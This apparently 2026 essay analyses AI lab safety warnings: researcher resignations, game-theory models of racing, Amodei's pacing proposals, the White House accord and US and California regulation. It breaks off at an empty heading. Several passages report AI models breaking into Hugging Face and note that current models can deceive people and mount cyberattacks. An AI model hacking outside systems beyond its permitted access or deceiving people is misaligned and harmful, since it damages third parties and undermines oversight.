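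The number of hires per departure mostly reflects growth, so it is weak evidence that the lab that talks most about danger is winning the competition for researchers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two labs each lose 100 people in a year, but one hires 2,200 and the other 300. Their ratios are 22 and 3, although the same number of people left each lab. Anthropic was growing very fast in 2025, which would have raised its ratio.

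The flow of staff from DeepMind to Anthropic also fits poorly with the claim that safety-minded people were moving to the most cautious lab. OpenAI lost several safety researchers in 2024, some very publicly. DeepMind had no comparable departures, yet its flow to Anthropic was even more lopsided than OpenAI's. Anthropic's rising share value and popular product would explain both flows. DeepMind, which has said much less about the dangers of its own models, also kept almost as large a share of its staff as Anthropic did. Noncompete agreements, which stop people from moving straight to a competitor, may explain part of that.

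Neither firm separates safety researchers from everyone else or asks people why they moved. SignalFire's figures predate the sharpest warnings, so they can't show the effect of those warnings. DeepMind's ratio was still falling in the summer of 2026, and in June DeepMind lost two of its most famous researchers in the same week, though neither move is evidence of fear. Southern (2026) reported in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* that Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, was going to OpenAI and that John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-folding system AlphaFold, was going to Anthropic.

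### The 2024 departures from OpenAI

In mid-2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to stop future AI from causing "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction", and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. The team got about 1% to 2%, according to New Yorker reporting summarized by Tech Brew. In May 2024 both of its leaders resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team. One leader, co-founder Ilya Sutskever, had backed the board's brief removal of Altman the previous November. The other, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns*.

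Other safety staff followed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left that spring, gave Fortune (2024) his explanation for the departures. He believed OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready for it, and he described the growing influence of the company's communications and lobbying teams and a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks. He couldn't speak for everyone who had resigned, and OpenAI did not respond to the magazine. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness, also left in October.

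These people worked on safety because they had been worried for years, so OpenAI's warnings didn't frighten them into leaving. Several seem to have left because the company's later actions didn't match what it had said about extinction. A warning can therefore indirectly cause a lab to lose staff, by giving them a standard to hold the company to.

Soon after Leike left OpenAI, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that jobs there were still highly sought after. Leike went to Anthropic, so at least one frontier lab gained from the dispute.

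### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On the evening of September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic that day. Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher who had studied mathematics at Cambridge, had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Most of the well-known people who had quit with warnings worked on safety, but Coxon had helped make the models more capable.

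He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He said staff at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake for civilization, while staff at Anthropic understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would behave as responsibly. In an appeal to other lab researchers, quoted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026), he attacked the belief in inevitability on which Anthropic was founded, asking whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

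No single discovery made him leave. He told TIME's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* that things were speeding up and were "not under control". He cited AI's recent results in mathematics as evidence of the speed and the break-in at Hugging Face as evidence of the lack of control. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety. He expected it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners", according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026).

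Leaving cost Coxon money, because Anthropic's staff own none of their shares until they have stayed six months, and he told Axios that he had left after four. He kept his shares in OpenAI. Some critics say he was at Anthropic for only about six weeks, and *I Agree With Jacob*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), cites a report that he had joined in July. His case is therefore weak evidence about how years at Anthropic affect people, though he had seen plenty at OpenAI.

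#### The replies

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered within hours that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, a personal estimate like those of the chief executives. He added that Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to get one. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* printed his reply alongside one from Marks, who wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years.

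Hubinger and Coxon roughly agree about the danger, but Coxon resigned and Hubinger stayed, so belief in the danger can't explain why some people leave and others stay.

A third researcher, Joe Benton, had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon resigned and was about to join METR, an independent organization that assesses AI systems. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted Benton among the Anthropic researchers who backed Coxon, but he had already left the company. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argued that the public won't support restraint while it can't see what happens inside the labs, and he wanted to work on making that visible.

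Anthropic told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". On September 13 Amodei went further and told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". But Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on improving models, while Amodei's essay called for a slower pace and said this didn't mean halting training. OpenAI declined to comment to several outlets, but its chief scientist, Pachocki, called for "extreme caution".

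The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz called Coxon's posts "sanctimonious doomer posting". Others noticed that the Wall Street Journal had published an interview with him 18 minutes before the first post appeared, but paddo considered this normal planning by someone who wanted to be heard. The posts reached legislators, among others, and the first had 169 million views within five days, compared with about 6 million for Leike's in 2024.

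Coxon said that before leaving he had talked to many colleagues, and that they broadly agreed with him about the risk. He said they stayed because of "this atmosphere of almost resignation". They assumed the race would go on without them, so they tried to make their own part of it as safe as they could.

### David Robinson and OpenAI

On October 3 David Robinson, who had led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, announced in The Atlantic that he had quit. He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch left too little room for care. He wanted the kind of rigor people expect of a nuclear plant, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

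Robinson objected to OpenAI's method of releasing a model, looking for problems and improving its safeguards. He wrote that this "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the models become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026), which relayed a TechCrunch report, quoted the essay. A week later he told the NPR host Scott Simon that the "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). OpenAI replied that it kept strengthening its safety and security practices, which doesn't answer his objection to the method.

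After three and a half years at OpenAI, Robinson called himself one of its longest-serving people. Most of the staff had therefore joined after the 2023 statement on extinction and weren't put off by it.

Some safety researchers leave because they are fired, and their departures can't be counted as protests. OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information shortly before Robinson quit. TechCrunch reported no connection between the dismissals and Robinson's resignation.

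### Where the leavers went

| Who | Left | What came next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google, May 2023 | Spoke publicly about the risks |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, spring 2024 | Founded the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI, May 2024 | Co-founded a new lab, Safe Superintelligence |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Joined Anthropic |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | Planned to write poetry, among other things |
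| Joe Benton | Anthropic, late August 2026 | Accepted a job at METR |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Hoped to explain to the public what is coming |
| David Robinson | OpenAI, October 2026 | Published his case in The Atlantic |

Of the eight, only Sutskever and Leike went on to other companies that build advanced AI, both in 2024. At that time, people who lost faith in OpenAI could move to a lab they trusted more. The three who left Anthropic in 2026 did not move to another lab. Eight famous cases can't establish a trend, but if there is one, safety-minded people have begun to leave the labs altogether instead of just changing employers.

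### Should safety-minded staff leave?

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 8, 2026), the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio addressed the scientists he had trained. He wrote that he had played down the dangers of AI for years because he loved the work, and that he suspected lab staff were now making the same mistake.

He then argued that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the claim that a particular company, or the United States, has to win the race. He also doubted governments would act in time. LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design, had just received more than $200 million from Canada and Germany, but it was short of people.

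Bengio conceded that there are "real reasons to continue", above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He was also recruiting for his own organization, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

The case for staying is that the labs would be worse without these people. A month earlier, Benton had described the dilemma his former colleagues felt. If they stop, "less conscientious people take their place", and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. The companies reason similarly about themselves. Bengio told Fortune (2026) in January that OpenAI and Anthropic believe they must stay at the frontier to do any good with AI.

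An example with invented numbers shows where the two sides differ. Suppose a safety researcher's work at a lab is worth 10 points to the world and her replacement's would be worth 7. If she leaves, the world loses 3 points, so she should go if she can do 5 points of good at an independent organization. But if the lab doesn't replace her, the world loses all 10, and she should stay. OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team after the team's leaders left, which suggests that labs don't always replace the people who leave. Bengio would dispute the 10 points. If safety work mainly helps a lab ship its next dangerous model, it could be worth almost nothing or even do harm, and then nearly any other job is better.

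The calculation is different for people like Coxon. Losing a pretraining researcher slows a lab somewhat, which anyone who fears the race should welcome, but losing a safety researcher may make it less cautious. Bengio addressed his appeal to the people who care most about safety, many of whom work on it. The slowdown from losing a pretraining researcher is probably small, since a lab can hire a replacement and Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code.

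Researchers may have more influence when they threaten to leave together than when they leave one at a time. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, the vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless he returned, and he was back within days. Nobody has organized anything on that scale to make a lab slow down. The closest effort is a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs, including senior researchers, asked for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described elite researchers who were staying and speaking up. Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to the growing alarm, which is modest evidence for that approach. But on August 28 OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

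### Data that would show the net flow

The number that matters is how many safety-minded researchers join the frontier labs minus how many leave, and the published ratios could hide a loss. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lab hires 1,100 people in a year and loses 50, a ratio of 22 to 1. If 20 of the hires and 30 of the leavers worked on safety, the lab's safety staff shrank by 10 despite the high overall ratio.

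An outsider could begin by listing everyone who has published research on AI safety and recording where each person worked every month since 2022. The list would show moves between labs and out of the field, and the outsider could compare the months before and after a major warning. It would miss people who work on safety without publishing, and it wouldn't show whether someone resigned or was dismissed.

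The labs have better records, including how many candidates turn down offers and what people say when they leave. If more candidates refused Anthropic after September 8, while refusals at Google stayed level, that would be decent evidence that Coxon's warning kept people away. People who never apply don't appear in anyone's records. To learn about them, researchers could show machine learning students the same job advertisement with or without a lab's own warning, chosen at random, and ask whether they would apply. The offers those students accepted a year later would be more informative, because saying they would apply doesn't commit them to anything.

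Anyone counting departures into 2027 will also have to allow for money. Anthropic is now a listed company, so staff who can sell their shares will be able to afford to leave, whether or not they are afraid of the technology.

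## Do competitors slow down, speed up or ignore the warnings?

Many of Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic stayed because they assumed the race would go on without them. The companies reason similarly about each other, so a warning is unlikely to slow the industry unless it changes what each lab expects its rivals to do. A small example from game theory, the study of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, shows how that could happen.

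### A race between two labs

Suppose two labs each choose between racing ahead and slowing down to work on safety. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lab A slows | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| Lab A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If lab B slows, lab A gets 4 points by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. A does one point better by racing in either case, and B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each. They would have gotten 3 each if both had slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even if neither lab is reckless.

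Suppose a credible warning convinces both labs that racing alone is dangerous even for the winner, so that its value falls from 4 to 2. Each lab now does better by slowing if the other slows, so a mutual slowdown can last. But if both are racing, a lab that slowed alone would get 0 instead of 1, so the warning doesn't guarantee a slowdown.

After the warning, A's best choice depends on p, the probability it assigns to B slowing. Slowing earns A 3p points on average and racing earns 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so slowing is better when p is above one half. Before the warning, racing earned 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p. That is one point more than the 3p from slowing, so A did better by racing however much it trusted B.

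A warning of extinction should also change the payoffs. If everyone dies whichever lab wins, a lab that slows alone is no worse off than if both labs raced. Slowing is then the better choice if there is any chance (p > 0) that the rival will slow too. A lab that believes its own warnings and still races must therefore think it matters a great deal which lab wins.

The same warning can also make racing more attractive. A rival might take it as evidence that the technology will soon be enormously valuable, and estimate the gain from racing alone at 5 instead of 4.

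*Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a table with the same ordering to set out the case for racing, then argues against it. Its main objections are that racing raises the risks, that people may overestimate the prize, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The last objection is important because the table treats B's choice as fixed while A decides. Real labs watch each other for years and can react to each other's recent moves.

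*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models several teams that can each gain speed by giving up safety. The team that finishes first determines the outcome, and the less safety it kept, the more likely a disaster. The danger can grow with the number of teams, the hostility between them and, surprisingly, how much they know about each other's capabilities. A team that learns a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners. A team that learns it has a huge lead can take more care, but in the model this doesn't make up for the harm done in close races.

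This is awkward for labs that want to warn people responsibly. Anthropic's June post on self-improving AI was more persuasive than a bare statement about extinction because it gave figures for how fast the company's research was moving, but competitors could read those figures too.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate rewards, but each one added to the player's own risk, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers concluded that unsafe development can result from early habits, the opponent's behavior and fear of falling behind, as well as from an appetite for risk. A warning can inform rivals of the risk without removing their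 fear of falling behind. But the experiment is only a rough guide to how labs behave, because the players bore their risk privately, whereas everyone would share an AI catastrophe.

### How OpenAI answered Mythos

After Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its main rival, OpenAI, put GPT-5.5 on general sale within about three weeks, although the model was nearly as good at hacking as the early version of Mythos. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". OpenAI must have nearly finished GPT-5.5 before Anthropic's announcement, so the warning can't have prompted the company to build it. The warning could have influenced who got access to GPT-5.5, but apparently it didn't.

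By September OpenAI was behaving much more like Anthropic. It delayed GPT-6 Astra and kept the model's strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers. Amodei would probably see this as support for what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices put pressure on the others. Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how he applies that pressure through hiring. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

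However, OpenAI had a more immediate reason for caution, because its own models had broken into Hugging Face in July. It might have restricted Astra even if Mythos had never existed.

Amodei concedes that his strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is running two races at once and drawing its competitors into both. He thinks this is a bad bargain because he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". He also suspects that some job candidates name a safety practice just to fit in, which would mislead other companies about what recruits care about.

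### What Amodei proposed in September

Amodei's (2026) essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for a slowdown and shook chipmakers' shares in September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which he thought could have become a catastrophe if a more capable group of agents had carried it out. He argued that every frontier lab should act as if the incident had happened to it.

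Amodei did not support a slowdown in 2023, when others proposed one, because he didn't see what researchers would do with the extra time. The models of that period couldn't deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so studying them for those dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can, which makes them worth studying. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

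His plan had three steps, with different conditions attached:

- Embedded evaluators. Each lab would give outside experts, such as those at METR, roughly the access that its own employees have. They would check whether the lab kept its safety commitments and would report incidents. Anthropic promised to do this whatever anyone else did.
- Coordination among democracies. Labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This step needs the other labs, and Amodei thought parts of it would need government support for legal reasons.
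- Global coordination. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Amodei's only unconditional promise was about inspection. He also set a limit on any slowdown among democracies, writing that if American companies slowed by more than their lead over China, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them. The size of that lead therefore determines how much the plan can improve safety, and Amodei didn't claim that it would be enough to make AI safe.

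### Nine hours of agreement

Amodei published the essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday, September 12. About an hour later, Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. "that we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis wrote at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct, although the details needed working through. Berkowitz (2026), who compiled this timeline in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, noted that the labs still had to show they agreed on what "slow" meant.

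These statements required little sacrifice, but they had some value. In the two-lab example, a slowdown depends on how likely each lab thinks the other is to join, and a public endorsement should raise that estimate at least slightly.

It is much less clear that Amodei's warning caused the agreement. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress wanted to act on AI, and Berkowitz suggested that a public commitment to safety might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. The debate about pacing had also begun before the essay. Mowshowitz's August post, *The Pacing of the Frontier*, described how much more alarmed many people had become as they learned about the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei may have given the other chief executives a convenient text to endorse when they already had reasons to say something similar.

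David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic that night to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know this was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

Other critics doubted that the companies should set the pace at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. In another post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he added that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". He also attacked Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, arguing that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, while Amodei's evaluators would have no such power.

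Karpf's point about penalties is stronger than his point about the IPO, because delaying an IPO doesn't slow a lab that can raise the money elsewhere. OpenAI put off its own IPO, and Altman said it would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions", but by the end of September the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

A joint slowdown could also be illegal, because antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products. Such agreements usually cost customers money. The labs have asked for an exemption, which Hanley and Rao (2026) call "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Their suspicion is reasonable, because from outside a genuine safety agreement would look like a cartel, with rivals spending less and releasing models more slowly. To tell the two apart, outsiders would need to see how the companies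 used the time, which would require something like Amodei's evaluators.

### What the labs did next

The one signed agreement came on September 29, when Trump hosted industry leaders at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company that trains frontier models should set up four layers of control:

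- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking outside systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Amodei got some of the auditing he had wanted, but none of the four layers limits how fast a company can train or release models, which he had also wanted. The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

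On the same day, OpenAI launched a range of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant. During Altman's speech, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leadership had dismissed internal safety concerns months before the first break-ins. OpenAI had also begun training a much more powerful model two weeks before Altman endorsed pacing. Heavy spending also continued, as Alphabet's October results showed.

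Anthropic slowed down somewhat. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that on November 30 Amodei announced the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, a period that could grow over time. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) reported that Anthropic also put off pretraining its next model until at least January. Press accounts differ on what the company had stopped. Eadicicco's CNN article *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reported that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. A pause in releases would do little to slow research, since a lab can keep training models and using them internally.

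Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how much time these steps would gain. He works at the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, and he based his figures on the group's model of AI progress.

| Step | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A 14-day wait, kept up for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
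| A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants in law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland assumed the training delay was six weeks and estimated that it would postpone the arrival of dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thought the model slightly underestimated the effect. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress.

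These figures are midpoints of very wide ranges, and Lifland is not neutral, since he wants AI research to pause as soon as possible. But his comparison is useful even if the exact numbers are wrong. Postponing a training run makes a better headline than a two-week wait, but the wait probably does more if the company keeps to it. Lifland also valued the wait as practice for longer ones.

Anthropic at least partly took up Sacks's dare, since it acted before any law required it to. Lotz reports that OpenAI responded by echoing the call for guardrails. So the clearest slowdown since September has been a small one by the lab that issued the warning.

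### China, Nvidia and Meta

Two days after the essay appeared, TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* (2026) reported that China had called the plan a "Cold War tactic". Berkowitz saw no sign that anyone in China was having a similar change of heart. Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States keeps restricting exports of advanced chips, so the offer can look to China like a request to stay behind.

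The two governments are still talking, however. In his November essay, Amodei praised the White House for steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline wouldn't slow either side down, but it might eventually help each judge what the other is doing.

Lifland thinks the disagreement over China undermines Amodei's whole approach. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He would pause first, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If that failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei wrote in November that a pause was "both infeasible and undesirable". Much of their dispute depends on how long alignment will take. If it takes only a year or two, the American lead might be long enough, and China's refusal would matter less.

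Nvidia sells chips to nearly every company in the AI race but isn't competing in it, so a slowdown threatens its sales more directly than anyone else's. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed with Trump in September that there would be no slowdown. Two weeks later he signed the accord and said that "safety is how trust is earned". These positions are compatible because the accord calls for audits but doesn't limit the pace of development. Michael Parekh (2026) noted in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Huang and Amodei had been on opposite sides all year over China and open-source AI.

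Meta's executives didn't sign the 2023 statement on extinction, and Mark Zuckerberg was not among the chief executives in Berkowitz's timeline. He did sign the accord, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that at the signing he talked about persuading the public that AI does what its makers intend. A company can keep that promise about reliability while trying to catch up as fast as possible.

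### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's commitments have come to depend more on what other labs do. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage catastrophic risks, took effect in September 2023. In it, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI.

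On February 24, 2026, Anthropic substantially rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own, such as publishing a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, from what it recommends for the whole industry. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 8 and kept this structure.

Anthropic applied the same logic in its June proposal on self-improving AI, saying it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. It said a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the missing wider public deliberation. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, relays that passage from the newsletter The Deep View and doubts that Amodei's later measures address the danger he describes.

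The case for such conditions is strong if a lab that slows alone gets the 0 in the table. A careful lab that stops while others continue gives up its influence and may leave the most capable models to less careful people. A conditional offer can help build the trust that a slowdown needs, because a rival that believes the offer can slow down without falling behind. The word "verifiably" matters because a promise nobody can check does little to stop a lab from accepting the deal and then cheating, which it has a reason to do if racing alone is still worth 4.

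The case against conditional promises to slow down is that the condition may never be met. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab will pause only if five rivals all join, and that each would join with a probability of 0.8. If they decide independently, the chance that all five join is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 0.33. At a probability of 0.5, it drops to about 0.03. Real labs would influence each other, which could make agreement more likely than this. But if every lab makes its promise conditional on all the others, one holdout is enough to release them all, and they can keep racing without breaking their promises.

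A company also risks little by making a promise like this, because nobody can accuse it of breaking the promise until the conditions are met. By contrast, Anthropic's 2023 policy could have embarrassed the company, because outsiders could have seen it continue without adequate safeguards and accused it of breaking its word.

A lab can make its conditional promise more believable by helping to bring about the condition. Anthropic has done some of this, and Amodei wrote in November that outside evaluators had begun work inside the company. Those evaluators can reassure Anthropic's competitors, but Anthropic can't confirm that OpenAI or Google has slowed unless those companies let in evaluators too. The auditors in the White House accord wouldn't show this, because they are there to check safety controls, and a company could have those in perfect order while training at full speed.

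Like the 14-day wait, the most drastic promise in Amodei's November essay doesn't depend on what competitors do. He believes AI can be built safely, and he wrote that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". But Anthropic alone decides whether that condition is met, and in September the head of its alignment science team said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

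## What do the warnings do to regulation?

A law would bind every lab in the country on the same day, which conditional promises can't do. A lab that fears both the technology and its rivals therefore has good reason to ask for one, and the frontier labs have done so on and off since 2023. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law limiting what they could train or release. The warnings did help produce executive orders, state laws and government testing bodies, though some of the consequences hurt Anthropic, the lab that had warned the most.

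### Hearings, pledges and institutes in 2023

On May 16, 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that if AI went wrong it could "go quite wrong". He asked for safety standards, independent audits, and a federal agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licenses.

Governments had begun to act on AI before the statement on extinction. In April, Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models. Vice President Kamala Harris met Altman, Amodei and other executives at the White House on May 4, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis on May 24. On June 7, eight days after the statement, Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety.

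In July the White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press that some of the commitments called for outside oversight but didn't say who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. In October President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. At the British summit in November, 28 countries, including China, agreed that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute that month.

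ChatGPT would have made governments act even without the warnings. The European Union had proposed its AI Act in 2021, before any of these warnings, and the first draft was mostly about uses such as hiring and policing. The warnings probably influenced what governments worried about more than whether they acted. A 2023 summit probably would not have focused on catastrophe if the heads of the leading labs had not been talking about it.

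Much of this did not last. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and Congress never created the licensing agency Altman proposed. The institutes survived under new names. The British one, now the AI Security Institute, grew out of the 2023 warnings and checked a later one when it tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Biden's order also influenced later bills. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that American bills often follow the order's approach of deciding which models to cover by the amount of computation used in training.

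### The labs and California's two bills

In 2024, California's bill SB 1047 gave the labs a chance to support binding rules. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. CSIS notes that the bill also placed duties on the auditors and on companies that supply computing power.

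OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules. Anthropic first asked for changes, including less enforcement before any harm had occurred, and legislators made many of them. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Musk supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that it covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security.

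The next bill, SB 53, was much less demanding. According to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, it would make the biggest companies disclose their safety protocols and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days. Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse it. Anthropic (2025) said it would have preferred federal rules but that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that AI companies opposed even this bill because they saw it as the first step toward heavier rules. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

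In May 2025, two years after asking for a licensing agency, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. He may have changed his mind about the danger, or about whether government could handle it. But a company that supports regulation in general while opposing each specific proposal gives legislators little they can turn into law, and its warnings come to look empty.

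By contrast, Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*, reported that Anthropic was lobbying members of Congress against a federal measure to stop states from regulating AI, and that this irritated White House officials. Congress rejected the ten-year moratorium, and a later attempt to attach a similar measure to defense legislation also failed, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. The moratorium would have prevented California from enforcing SB 53.

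### What Mythos changed in Washington

The clearest case of a warning influencing the federal government came in spring 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" after Mythos was announced in April, most visible among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing AI's risks to national security. Bullock works at LawAI, a research group on law and AI.

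In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, the renamed American institute) examine early versions of their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. In early June, Trump signed an executive order on government access to unreleased models. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that concern about Mythos had prompted the order. The first draft allowed the government up to 90 days with each model, the companies wanted 14, and the final order set the limit at 30.

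Officials seem to have been reacting to Anthropic's announcement as well as to the model's abilities. OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5 was already on general sale, yet CGTN traced the order to Anthropic's model, which the public couldn't use. The warning also had two advantages that none of the extinction warnings had: it was about banks, hospitals and government computers, which officials were already responsible for protecting, and a government body had tested the claim within weeks.

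### "Policy on the AI Exponential"

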